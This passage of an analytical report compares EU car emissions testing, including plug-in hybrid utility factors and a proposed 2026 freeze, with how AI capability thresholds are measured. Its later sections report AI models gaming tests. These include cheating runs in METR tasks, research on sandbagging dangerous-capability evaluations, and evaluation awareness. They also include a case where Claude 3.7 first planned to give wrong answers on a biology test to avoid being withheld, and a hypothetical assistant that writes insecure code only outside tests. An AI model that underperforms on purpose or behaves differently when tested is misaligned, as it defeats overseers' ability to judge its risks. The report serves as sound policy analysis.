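| Plug-in hybrids | 13.7% | 39.6 | 139.4 | 252% |

When the Commission gave more weight to cars that had driven further, the gap fell to 20.4% for petrol and 16.7% for diesel. These lower figures are a better guide to how much the official values understate total fuel use.

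The sample was small and uneven. Ford's German company and Mercedes supplied 43% of the cars, because few carmakers made full use of wireless transmission. The petrol and diesel cars were about 7% heavier than the average for that year. Heavy cars exceed their official values by more grams than light ones, so the sample probably overstates the average gap.

Díaz and colleagues at the ICCT used the European Environment Agency's first set of readings, for cars registered in 2021, and two larger sets the agency published in 2025. After removing incomplete records, duplicates and implausible values, they had data on about 7.8 million cars. They counted hybrids that cannot be plugged in as combustion cars.

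| Year of registration | Combustion cars covered | Gap | Plug-in hybrids covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 41% | 18% | 54% | 265% |
| 2022 | 32% | 18% | 38% | 323% |
| 2023 | 13% | 19% | 16% | 401% |

For diesel cars from 2021, the two analyses produced similar figures, 18.1% and 17.5%. For petrol cars, Díaz and colleagues found 17.8%, about 6 percentage points less than the Commission. The main reason is probably that they had readings for 39% of that year's petrol cars, while the Commission had readings for 5%.

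Their methods also differ, though this matters less. The Commission compares average road emissions with average official emissions, while Díaz and colleagues calculate a gap for each car and then average the gaps. This changes the result by less than half a percentage point. Díaz and colleagues also weight each model by the number registered, which lowers the gap for 2021 by less than one percentage point.

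Weighting has a larger effect for 2023. Without it, the gap for combustion cars would be about 23% instead of 19%, so the slow growth in the table depends partly on this adjustment. The gap in the drivers' logs also rose by about 1.5 points between 2021 and 2023, which supports the weighted result. The Commission assumed a gap of about 16% when it prepared the CO2 standards, so the gap for combustion cars is only slightly larger than it had planned for.

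The averages hide large differences between makes. Over the three years, Toyota's combustion cars emitted 9% more than their official values, while Renault's and Fiat's emitted 26% more. The monitor data do not show how much of the excess is due to the cars, their drivers or the way each company prepared its cars for the test.

#### The effect on claimed progress

Official average emissions of new cars, including electric ones, fell by 28%, from 147 g/km in 2018 to 106 g/km in 2023. Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Excluding electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and emissions on the road by 1%.

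The estimated reductions in emissions on the road are probably too low. There are no monitor readings for cars registered before 2021, so the researchers used drivers' logs for the earlier years. In years with both sources, the logs give a gap 5 to 7 points smaller than the monitors do. If the same was true in 2018, emissions on the road started from a higher level than estimated and fell by about 19 or 20%. Without electric cars, the reduction would be about 6%. Both figures are still well below the official ones.

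### How the rules calculate a plug-in hybrid's emissions

About a tenth of the cars with an engine registered in 2021 were plug-in hybrids. Including them raises the average gap for 2021 to 2023 from 18% to 47%, according to Díaz and colleagues. That average overstates their effect, because a car with a very low official value can have a very large percentage gap. In total grams, combustion cars and plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 together emitted roughly 26% more than their official values.

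Laboratories test a plug-in hybrid with a charged battery and again with an empty one. The rules then combine the two results:

official value = utility factor × battery-mode emissions + (1 − utility factor) × engine-mode emissions

The utility factor is the share of a plug-in hybrid's driving that regulators assume is done on battery power. Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 150 g/km in engine mode. Its official value is 30 g/km with a utility factor of 80%, 69 g/km with 54%, and 99 g/km with 34%.

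If the same car emits 139 g/km on the road, the average the Commission found, its gap is 363% with the first factor, 101% with the second and 40% with the third.

The factor comes from a curve in the regulation. Its input is the car's electric range divided by a fixed reference distance, so a longer range gives a higher factor. Transport & Environment (2022) explains that regulators based the original curve on the use of conventional cars, because they lacked data on plug-in hybrids. Data from conventional cars can show how far people drive, but not how often they would charge a battery.

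### Charging habits and car design

Some of the gap for plug-in hybrids is the ordinary difference between laboratory and road emissions. Petrol and diesel cars in the Commission's sample emitted about 21% more than their official values. If the same excess applied to all the fuel that plug-in hybrids burned, it would account for about 24 of the 100 g/km by which they exceeded their official values. The other three quarters arise because the engine powers more of the driving than the formula assumes.

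Drivers' charging habits explain much of this. Privately owned plug-in hybrids emitted three times their official value and company-owned ones five times, according to *EU to End Undercounting of Plug-in Hybrid Emissions* (2022), a Transport & Environment article republished by CleanTechnica. Drivers whose employer pays for fuel but not electricity save no money by charging at home.

The gap also varies between countries. Electrek's *Yet another study shows plug-in hybrids aren't as clean as we thought* (2024) reports gaps from 176% in Finland to 287% in Poland, and links Germany's 284% to company cars that drivers never charge. Carmakers sell many of the same models throughout Europe, so these differences suggest that how people use the cars matters a great deal. But poor charging in a few countries cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap is very large even in Finland.

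Transport & Environment blames the cars, which it says have small batteries, weak electric motors and large engines. If the motor is too weak for hard acceleration, the engine has to start even when the battery is full. The monitors record the distance driven this way separately from the distance driven with the engine off, so they could help separate the effects of design and charging. The European Commission names charging, driving patterns and vehicle technology as causes but does not say how much each contributes.

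The gap has grown since 2021 because official fuel consumption fell while consumption on the road rose slightly. *Real-world Fuel Consumption and Potential Future Regulation of Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicles*, a study by the German energy transition research project Ariadne, analysed about one million cars. Between cars registered in 2021 and those registered in 2023, consumption on the road rose to around 6.0 to 6.2 litres per 100 km, while the official value for petrol plug-in hybrids fell from 1.7 to 1.25 litres.

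If consumption on the road had stayed at 6 litres, the lower official value would have raised the gap from 253% to 380%. Díaz and colleagues found almost the same rise for petrol plug-in hybrids, from 257% to 387%. Carmakers had thus reduced official consumption by about a quarter without reducing consumption on the road, presumably in large part by giving new models a longer electric range.

A longer range should save fuel if people charge as often as before. Road consumption did not fall, which suggests that drivers used little of the extra range or that larger, more powerful cars cancelled out the benefit. Charging habits therefore explain much of the gap, but most of its recent growth comes from official values that fell in response to the formula.

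Fitting a larger battery is lawful and can be a real improvement. But the formula gives the carmaker full credit whether or not anyone charges the car. The portion of the saving that exists only in the official value is similar to the gain from tuning a car for the test, although the underlying mistake was in the regulators' curve.

### The correction and the proposed freeze

The EU agreed in July 2022 to correct the curve in two steps by increasing the reference distance. The ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022) lists the distances and the dates planned under the Euro 6 rules. The factors for a car with a 100 km electric range come from Transport & Environment, as reported in Standart's *ЕК готви нови промени за плъг-ин хибридите*. The last column shows the result of applying them to a car that emits 0 g/km in battery mode and 150 g/km in engine mode.

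| | Reference distance | New models | All new cars | Factor at 100 km range | Official value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 800 km | Before 2025 | Before 2026 | 90% | 15 g/km |
| First step | 2,200 km | January 2025 | January 2026 | 66% | 51 g/km |
| Second step | 4,260 km | January 2027 | January 2028 | 44% | 84 g/km |

With the first step, a car that can drive 100 km on its battery gets the factor previously given to a car with a range of about 36 km. With the second, it gets the factor previously given for a range of about 19 km.

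The timetable was already a compromise. According to Transport & Environment's *Making PHEVs count*, an early draft would have left a large gap until around 2030, and a later draft still left a gap of 25 g/km until 2027. The Commission was also due to review the second step by the end of 2024, using data from the monitors.

Euro 7 brought the second step forward slightly, to 29 November 2026 for new models. In December 2025, Energy Connects' *EU Mulls Five-Year Respite From Combustion Ban for Hybrids* reported that the Commission intended to defer the step. The Commission formally proposed the deferral on 28 November 2026, one day before the step was due.

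The Commission wants to keep the 2025 factor until the end of 2029 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) reports that the Commission has begun consulting the member states' representatives in its Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The change would apply retroactively from 29 November, but as of 30 November 2026 it was still a proposal, and member states and the European Parliament could object. From January 2030, the Commission plans to update the factor regularly using data on how people drive these cars.

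#### What the freeze is worth

For the car in the table, the freeze keeps the official value at 51 g/km instead of 84 g/km. If such cars make up a tenth of a company's sales, its average is 3.3 g/km lower. At €95 per gram, that saves the company about €310 for every car it sells, plug-in hybrid or not, if it would otherwise miss its target by that much.

The proposal also creates a step like those Sallee and Slemrod studied in fuel economy ratings. In the examples above, the first and second corrections differ by 20 to 22 percentage points. A new model with a range of 80 km would therefore have an official value about 30 g/km lower than an almost identical one with a range of 79 km. Carmakers have a strong reason to reach 80 km in the range test, and researchers should be able to see whether unusually many models have ranges just above 80 km.

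#### The arguments for and against

The Commission says the freeze gives carmakers short-term flexibility to invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourages longer electric ranges. It also wants "to maintain continuity and consistency" in the calculation (Potter, 2026, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*).

The original curve and the 2025 factor both reward longer ranges, and some evidence supports this. Electrek reports that in earlier studies, models with larger batteries drove more on electricity and emitted less. But in Ariadne's figures, average fuel consumption did not fall between 2021 and 2023, so a longer range in the laboratory does not guarantee cleaner driving.

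The VDA had campaigned for a delay. It warned that the second step would threaten around 50,000 jobs in Germany, particularly among suppliers, Standart reports. The association welcomed the proposal but criticised the end date of 2029, which it says gives companies too little certainty, according to ecomento's *Neue Emissionsberechnung für Plug-in-Hybride soll erst 2030 kommen* (2026). Carmakers have already invested in plug-in hybrids, and a higher official emissions value makes these cars less useful for meeting the 2030 CO2 targets.

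The VDA would rather raise the share of electric driving than lower the factor, for example through incentives or cars that require regular charging. This would address the cause of much of the gap, but it would justify a higher factor only once people charge more. The association also states that most owners drive mainly on electricity, which is hard to reconcile with average consumption of about 6 litres per 100 km.

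Transport & Environment opposes the freeze. Its latest figure, from September 2026, is that plug-in hybrids emit about six times their official value on average. It has also put the hidden cost of fuel and charging at €500 a year for the average car. In *Smoke screen*, a report for the group, Navas Gohlke and Gimbert (2025) called for both corrections to go ahead. They also want regular updates and a separate correction for each carmaker, both starting in 2030, so that companies whose customers charge their cars would do better than those whose customers don't.

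The ICCT also wants the second step to apply as planned, because buyers would otherwise pay more for fuel than they would expect from the official figure. According to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*, the Commission acknowledges in its draft that average road emissions differ significantly from official values.

The critics have the stronger case on accuracy, since readings from millions of cars consistently support them. The case for the freeze rests on jobs, investment and the cost of meeting the 2030 targets. The EU could address those concerns openly by changing the targets, which would leave buyers with a more accurate figure. The United States has made a choice similar to the Commission's. Electrek reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged in 2024 that its utility factors were too high, but postponed the correction from 2027 to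 2031.

### Adjusting carmakers' results if the gap grows

Monitor readings currently have little direct effect on a carmaker. Authorities can use them to decide which groups of cars to retest, but the CO2 targets still depend on official values alone.

Article 12 of Regulation 2019/631, the law that sets the CO2 targets, requires the Commission to monitor the gap and prevent it from growing. By 2026 at the latest, the Commission must also assess whether it could use the monitor data to adjust each carmaker's average emissions from 2030 onward, as Díaz and colleagues explain. Unlike the utility factor, which changes a model's official value before anyone has driven it, this adjustment would correct a company's results after its cars have been on the road.

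Suppose a carmaker's gap was 18% in the reference years and later grows to 22%, while its official average equals its target of 90 g/km. One possible adjustment would multiply the official average by 1.22 ÷ 1.18, giving 93 g/km. The company would then be 3 g/km over its target and owe about €290 per car.

Such an adjustment would remove most of the reward for tuning. If a carmaker lowered its official average by 3 g/km without changing its cars' emissions on the road, its gap would grow, and the adjustment would add the 3 g/km back. Díaz and colleagues recommend a version that lowers a company's later targets to make up for its excess emissions, and they think the data would allow it to start in 2027.

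Carmakers could reasonably object that they do not control how people drive. Cheaper fuel or faster traffic could widen the gap for every company, and a plug-in hybrid's emissions depend heavily on whether its owner charges it. The Commission could allow for changes that affect all carmakers, but it would be harder to separate the effect of a company's designs from the effect of its customers' habits.

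The mechanism would also use whatever gap exists at the start as its baseline, so the choice of reference years matters, as it did when the EU converted its targets to the WLTP. If those years fall within the freeze, the plug-in hybrids the freeze covers will have low official values and a large gap. Correcting the utility factor in 2030 would then shrink the gap on paper, and carmakers could tune their cars again for some time before the gap returned to its starting level. To prevent this, the Commission would have to recalculate the starting gap with the corrected factor.

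## How AI capability thresholds could be tuned to

AI rules also impose duties based on measurements, but the legal thresholds are mostly based on the amount of computing used to train a model. Developers' own policies rely more on tests of what a model can do, so they are the closest comparison to vehicle emissions testing.

### Where measurements enter AI rules

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models that can perform many kinds of task. Developers must test these models and assess and reduce their dangers. Article 51 of the Act puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable methods such as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score.

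The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Engineers often estimate the main training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over.

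Training compute is an input, so a developer cannot lower it by testing the model less thoroughly. The developer can train a slightly smaller model, much as Japanese carmakers changed cars' weights to suit the rule, or try to count fewer operations. Recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, limits the second option by also counting the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

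The recital calls compute only one of the relevant approximations of capability and asks for benchmarks to supplement it. Test results already matter both above and below the compute threshold. A developer above it can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A low score can therefore help remove legal duties. Below the threshold, the Commission can still designate a model under Annex XIII of the Act, whose criteria include benchmarks and evaluations as well as model size, training data and number of users.

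The European Commission says it could change the compute threshold or add other thresholds. An external study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying high-impact capabilities by combining scores from a range of existing benchmarks into a few overall measures. If the Commission adopted that method, benchmark scores would directly help decide a model's legal status. Combining many benchmarks would make it harder for a developer to change the result by changing a model's score on any one of them.

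California and New York also use training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they use thresholds to identify dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Both laws set the compute threshold but let developers set the capability thresholds.

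The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also uses capability thresholds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. A developer that signs it must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier its model has not reached. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer must take steps such as holding the model back, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

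AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that setting risk tiers in advance is an advantage, because companies must decide early which capabilities would be unacceptable instead of using their discretion around the time of release. But a developer that signs the code comes close to writing its own limit, which no carmaker was allowed to do for NOx, although the developer has to justify its tiers to the regulator.

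In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided whether one of their own models had crossed capability thresholds that the company itself had written. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety policy, and restricted access to the full version of those capabilities. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

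| Rule | What it measures | Who sets the threshold | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, presumption | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | EU legislature; the Commission can change it | Binding, but open to challenge |
| AI Act, designation | Evaluations, size, users and other criteria | European Commission, for each model | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Measured capabilities | The developer | Voluntary |
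| California and New York | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, and revenue | State legislature | Binding |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | Dangerous capabilities | The developer | Voluntary, but California requires large developers to follow what they publish |

### The car test and the AI test compared

Most parts of the old laboratory test have a counterpart in the testing of AI models:

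| Car test under the NEDC | AI test |
|---|---|
| Fixed driving schedule | Set of tasks |
| Preparation of the car and the laboratory | Elicitation |
| Pre-production car | Model version tested |
| Testing body that the carmaker chose and paid | Developer's own staff, or an evaluator it chose |
| 4% tolerance on the declared value | Scoring rules and safety margin |

Carmakers knew every second of the NEDC in advance. Developers likewise know the tasks in a public benchmark, and a model that has seen them in training can score well without a matching gain in ability. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the usual concern is instead that developers often choose the tasks themselves. A set of short questions reveals little about whether a model can carry out a long project, just as the gentle NEDC revealed little about emissions under heavy load.

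**Elicitation** is the effort testers put into getting a model to show everything it can do. They can give it more computing time, better tools, clearer instructions or extra training. They can also give it more attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 20% of independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

With a threshold of 50%, the same model scores well below the threshold if testers count one attempt and well above it if they count the best of five. Neither choice is dishonest in itself. One attempt is a fair measure of how the model would serve a customer who tries only once, while the best of five is closer to what a criminal willing to keep trying could get out of it.

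The Code of Practice settles part of this by requiring signatories to match both the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve and the tools and software the model will have in normal use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared this requirement with what eight developers reported and found, for example, flexible computing limits in cyber tests and best-of-five results in tests of weapons-related knowledge. The developers' reports show that some made an effort, but readers will find it much harder to tell from them how much ability a greater effort would have uncovered.

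A developer can get a low score simply by putting less effort into the test, which from outside looks the same as a small budget or a tight deadline. This is harder to spot than a mechanic taping over a car's doors, which an inspector might notice because it is unusual.

Carmakers could submit specially prepared cars for approval. Similarly, in April 2025 Meta entered a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" in LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare the answers of two models. It briefly reached second place, but Meta released a different version of Llama-4 Maverick (Ferrara, 2026, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*). LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the ranking's policy as expected, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and changed its rules.

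For dangerous capabilities, the choice of version can have the opposite effect, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses may score close to zero even if it still has the ability. The Code of Practice therefore defines "model" for risk assessments to include the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. A developer that tested only the public version would measure the model's ability and its safeguards together.

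**The tester.** AI developers run many of the tests on their own premises with their own staff, and outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to work with an unreleased model. The code requires independent external evaluations, except when a model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

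The Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider whether an expert had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. The NEDC had no such rule to guard against commercial ties between testers and carmakers.

The code requires signatories to leave a safety margin for error when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and it names weak elicitation as one source of that error. This margin counts against the developer, unlike the NEDC's 4% tolerance, which favoured the carmaker. The code does not specify the margin's size, so a developer can still choose a small one.

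### Why a developer wants two different scores

Carmakers benefited from low CO2 figures in almost every way until the switch to the WLTP test briefly made high figures profitable. AI developers always have mixed incentives, because they want high scores on the abilities they sell and low scores on the abilities that would oblige them to delay a release, restrict access or pay for more security.

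Commercially useful and dangerous capabilities often overlap. A model that is good at finding faults in software is useful both to the company that wrote the software and to someone who wants to break into it. A developer therefore gains little from making its model less able in general, and gains most if the model does well on commercial benchmarks but poorly on dangerous-capability tests. The overlap also makes selective underperformance harder to hide, since outsiders would have reason to suspect a model with outstanding programming scores and weak results in cyber tests.

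OpenAI accepted a classification for Astra that restricted how it could offer the product, which counts against the idea that developers always report their models as below the threshold. But in announcing the classification, OpenAI also told customers that Astra was exceptionally capable. Crossing a biological weapons threshold offers less of this commercial benefit, so a developer's decisions about that threshold are a better test of how it handles an unwelcome result.

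The Code of Practice also contains an incentive like the one behind the inflated WLTP values. A developer has lighter duties for a new model if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one that has already gone through the full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on any of a set of quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may also disregard small capability increases that do not materially raise the risk.

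A developer that wants the exemption would like the old model to score high and the new one to score low. Suppose the old model scores 60% with thorough elicitation and 50% with little effort, and the new model would score 65% and 55%. If the developer tests both with the same effort, the new model scores 5 points higher. If it tests the old model thoroughly and the new one with little effort, the new model scores 5 points lower and appears to qualify.

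The code partly protects against this. Developers must run the benchmarks to the same standard as other evaluations, allow for measurement errors, and report that they know of no material difference from the reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, so a developer normally cannot use one exempted model to exempt the next while capability rises in small steps.

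An AI capability threshold is a single cutoff, so developers would benefit from tuning mainly when a model is near it. A model far above the threshold would need a very large reduction in measured capability to fall below it. Researchers could detect cars bunching at a cutoff because they had data on thousands of versions. Only a handful of AI models come near a given threshold in any year, so researchers would learn very little from the same statistical check.

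### One model, three results

More models count as near a threshold when a testing choice can move the result further. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, provided an example in June 2026. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring these runs gave 71 hours. A model cheats when it passes a task without solving it as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

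The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. If a rule imposed extra duties at 40 hours, roughly a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the threshold on one calculation and above it on the other two, even though the model and its answers are the same in all three.

A model that cheats on a test has not shown that it can do the work, so a customer would want to count the run as a failure. But finding and exploiting a flaw is also an ability, and it may be close to the one that matters for a cyber threshold, which is a reason to count the run as a success. A regulator would have to decide how to score such runs before the test, because afterwards everyone involved would know which choice puts the model over the threshold.

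The factor of 24 exaggerates the problem somewhat. Success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer, so a modest change in the number of passes can shift the task length at which a model succeeds half the time by many hours. METR has also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures exceed that limit. It did not regard the June results as robust. A threshold based on the share of tasks solved would move less. Still, the existing tasks are too short for the most capable models, which are the ones that thresholds are meant to catch.

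METR had no stake in the result and published all three figures, so the example doesn't suggest manipulation. It does show how much a developer could influence its result if it chose the scoring method and reported only one figure.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise laboratory tests. Some AI models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use without anyone having programmed them to, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Ferrara cites experiments by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished the two with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that for a randomly chosen test conversation and a randomly chosen ordinary one, the model rates the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time.

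A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a less clear-cut case. The test's documentation stated that a high score in biology would prevent a model's release. In its written reasoning, Claude 3.7 first planned to give some wrong answers, then concluded that it was probably being tested on ethics and submitted the correct ones. The result was accurate, but partly because the model had recognised a test.

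The same paper uses a simple calculation to explain what is at stake. A company tests a programming assistant 1,000 times before customers use it 10,000 times. At the start, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is "misaligned", which here means that it sometimes writes insecure code on purpose. If a misaligned assistant does this in 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested, the chance that it passes every test is

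0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

After 1,000 clean results, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are therefore less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant recognises every test and writes secure code only during tests, it is as certain to pass as a harmless one. The 1,000 results then provide no information, and the chance of misalignment is still 50%.

Real models fall somewhere between these cases because they recognise tests imperfectly. The calculation concerns harmful behaviour, but the same logic applies to capability thresholds, which depend on whether a model shows its full ability. A long series of low scores is strong evidence of low ability only if the model would have scored higher had it been able to.

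### What researchers have found so far

Companies have adapted products to look better on tests. Besides the Llama-4 case, Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones whose software raises performance while common benchmarks are running. They write that in most historical cases of this kind, the impulse to deceive the tester came from people.

*AI Sandbagging* shows in experiments that language models can be made to underperform deliberately on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on tests of harmless ones. A low score can therefore be wrong, but the researchers induced this behaviour to study it.

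In principle, a developer could also tune results by stopping elicitation early, testing a version with strong safeguards, or choosing the scoring method after seeing the results. The Code of Practice prohibits its signatories from doing some of this. It is unknown how often any of this happens, because an outsider would need the developer's internal records to tell a tuned result from a careless one.

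Neither Ferrara's collection of thirty cases nor the examples in Kovařík and colleagues include a company that lowered a dangerous-capability score to stay below a threshold. This is some evidence that companies have not done so, since the researchers were looking for deceptive behaviour in tests. But it is weaker evidence than a similar absence of cases would be for cars, because drivers' fuel records could expose a gap between CO2 emissions in tests and on the road. Ordinary users of an AI model do not try to build weapons with it, so their experience reveals little about whether it could help someone who did. The public version also has safeguards that make it harder for outsiders to repeat the developer's test.

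Capability thresholds are also new, and most have so far been voluntary. A developer that writes its own threshold can openly change the policy instead of tuning the test result. If crossing a threshold had more serious consequences and the threshold were harder to change, developers would probably face more pressure to tune results, as carmakers seem to have under binding targets.

### Does a defeat device need an intention?

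Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, proposes to apply the legal term "defeat device" to AI. His preprint, which has not been through peer review, sets three conditions:

- **Discriminator:** some measurable property of the input, π, is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or less common.
- **Swap:** the model behaves systematically differently depending on π, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this.
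- **Gap:** on the test's stated criterion, the average result is better in tests than in use, so that E(test) − E(use) ≥ Δ, where Δ is greater than zero.

In Volkswagen's case, π would be a steering wheel that does not move while the car drives at speed. The swap is the change in exhaust recirculation, and the gap is the extra NOx emitted on the road. A model that openly refuses a request because the request looks like a safety test does not qualify, because its behavior is not concealed.

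The third condition needs care when applied to capability tests, where a low score may be the favourable one. Ferrara resolves this by separating what a test formally rewards from what it is meant to find out. If the formal criterion is "approved for release", a model that hides an ability does better on that criterion but defeats the test's purpose.

Ferrara's formula is broader than his description of a device that detects a test, because it only requires a property that occurs at different rates in tests and in use. Air temperature is such a property for cars, so an undisclosed temperature window could qualify even if its designers never thought about the test. This is close to the EU Court's reading. An AI model that answers worse in languages testers rarely use might also qualify. Ferrara wants to exclude such accidental weaknesses, but his formula does not clearly do so.

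His examples have the same problem. Several concern models that treat people differently because of their dialect or personal characteristics, which is a serious fault but has little to do with recognising a test. He classes 19 of the 30 cases as "emergent", meaning they arose in training without anyone installing them, and 11 as engineered. Since he selected and classified published cases, the counts are not estimates of how common either type is. The Llama-4 case, which he counts as engineered, resembles a specially prepared test car more than Volkswagen's software, because the company supplied a different model and no model had to detect a test.

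The strongest part of the proposal is its claim that a defeat device can arise without a designer. Kovařík and colleagues describe how this happened in an experiment with self-copying computer programs. The researchers wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves quickly, so they measured the copying rate in test episodes. The programs evolved to copy slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. Nobody intended this, and the programs didn't understand the test. Variants that happened to copy slowly during the tests survived.

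Ferrara proposes, as a working hypothesis, that training can have a similar effect on AI models because it reinforces whatever earns a good evaluation. He acknowledges that the main experiments behind this hypothesis have drawn criticism because their results change considerably when researchers reword the model's instructions.

A model that shows less than its full ability in testing can score below a threshold it would otherwise cross, and it will then lack the safeguards required above that threshold. This makes the threshold less reliable whether or not the company intended the model to underperform.

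Whether a behaviour was intended or emerged in training may matter a great deal for legal responsibility. The High Court in London required an intention to treat the test differently, so emergent behaviour would probably not have met its definition. The EU Court's reading depends more on what the function does in normal use and would be easier to extend to emergent behaviour. Both courts were interpreting a law about cars, and Ferrara leaves who is culpable for emergent behaviour to a later paper.

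The Code of Practice requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. A developer could therefore fall short by not checking for deception, even if it never wanted a false result. A developer that finds signs of deception and reports the low score anyway is in a worse position, because it knows the score may be wrong.

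## Which remedies from car testing carry over to AI

Each change that European regulators made to car testing has a rough counterpart in AI. As of early December 2026, most of the AI versions are voluntary, and several exist only as pilots or proposals.

| Remedy for cars | Nearest AI practice or proposal | Main backers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More realistic test | Longer, open-ended tasks; studies with human subjects | Independent evaluators | In use, voluntary |
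| Unpredictable conditions | Private questions; experiments that evaluators design themselves | Independent evaluators | Partial, under contracts with developers |
| Testers the firm does not choose | Annual audits; evaluators inside companies; government testing | Illinois; Anthropic and OpenAI; Anthropic's chief executive | Audits from 2028; pilots under way; proposal |
| Retesting of products in use | Repeated outside reviews of a developer's risk reports | Anthropic and METR | Voluntary |
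| Monitoring in use | Monitoring after release; incident reports | Policy researchers; several US states | Methods still immature |
| Scheduled recalibration | New task sets and new measures | METR, OpenAI | No fixed schedule |

### More realistic tests

The WLTP brought official CO2 figures closer to on-road emissions partly because its driving schedule was more like ordinary driving. AI evaluators can do something similar by replacing short tasks that a program can mark automatically with long, open-ended ones. METR did this in November 2026 when it updated its time-horizon measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical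 arguments.

The NEDC nearly always made cars look better than they were, but an unrealistic AI test can either overstate or understate a model's ability. Automatically marked tasks may overstate what a model can do in work that has no clear right answer, because training has improved models most where a program can check the result. The same tasks may understate a model's ability if testers make little effort to get its best performance. A regulator therefore can't assume that a more realistic test will be stricter.

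To assess biological weapons risk, many developers use the Virology Capabilities Test by the nonprofit SecureBio, which asks how to troubleshoot complex laboratory procedures. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. But a high score does not establish that a model can help an amateur succeed in a laboratory.

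An uplift study comes closer to this by measuring whether people do a harmful task better with the model than with existing tools. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* calls these studies strong signals of real risk, but they need human subjects and take too long to fit easily into the period before a release. Developers are unlikely to rely on them for release decisions unless a rule allows time for them.

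### Unpredictable conditions

Traffic makes every RDE trip different, and Euro 7 lets authorities vary the test in ways that carmakers cannot foresee. Private test questions serve a similar purpose in AI. SecureBio wrote its virology questions so that nobody could find them online, which makes a model less likely to have learned the answers in training.

Evaluators can also decide on new experiments after seeing how a model behaves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it goes, but it is limited to that run and to the access OpenAI has agreed to.

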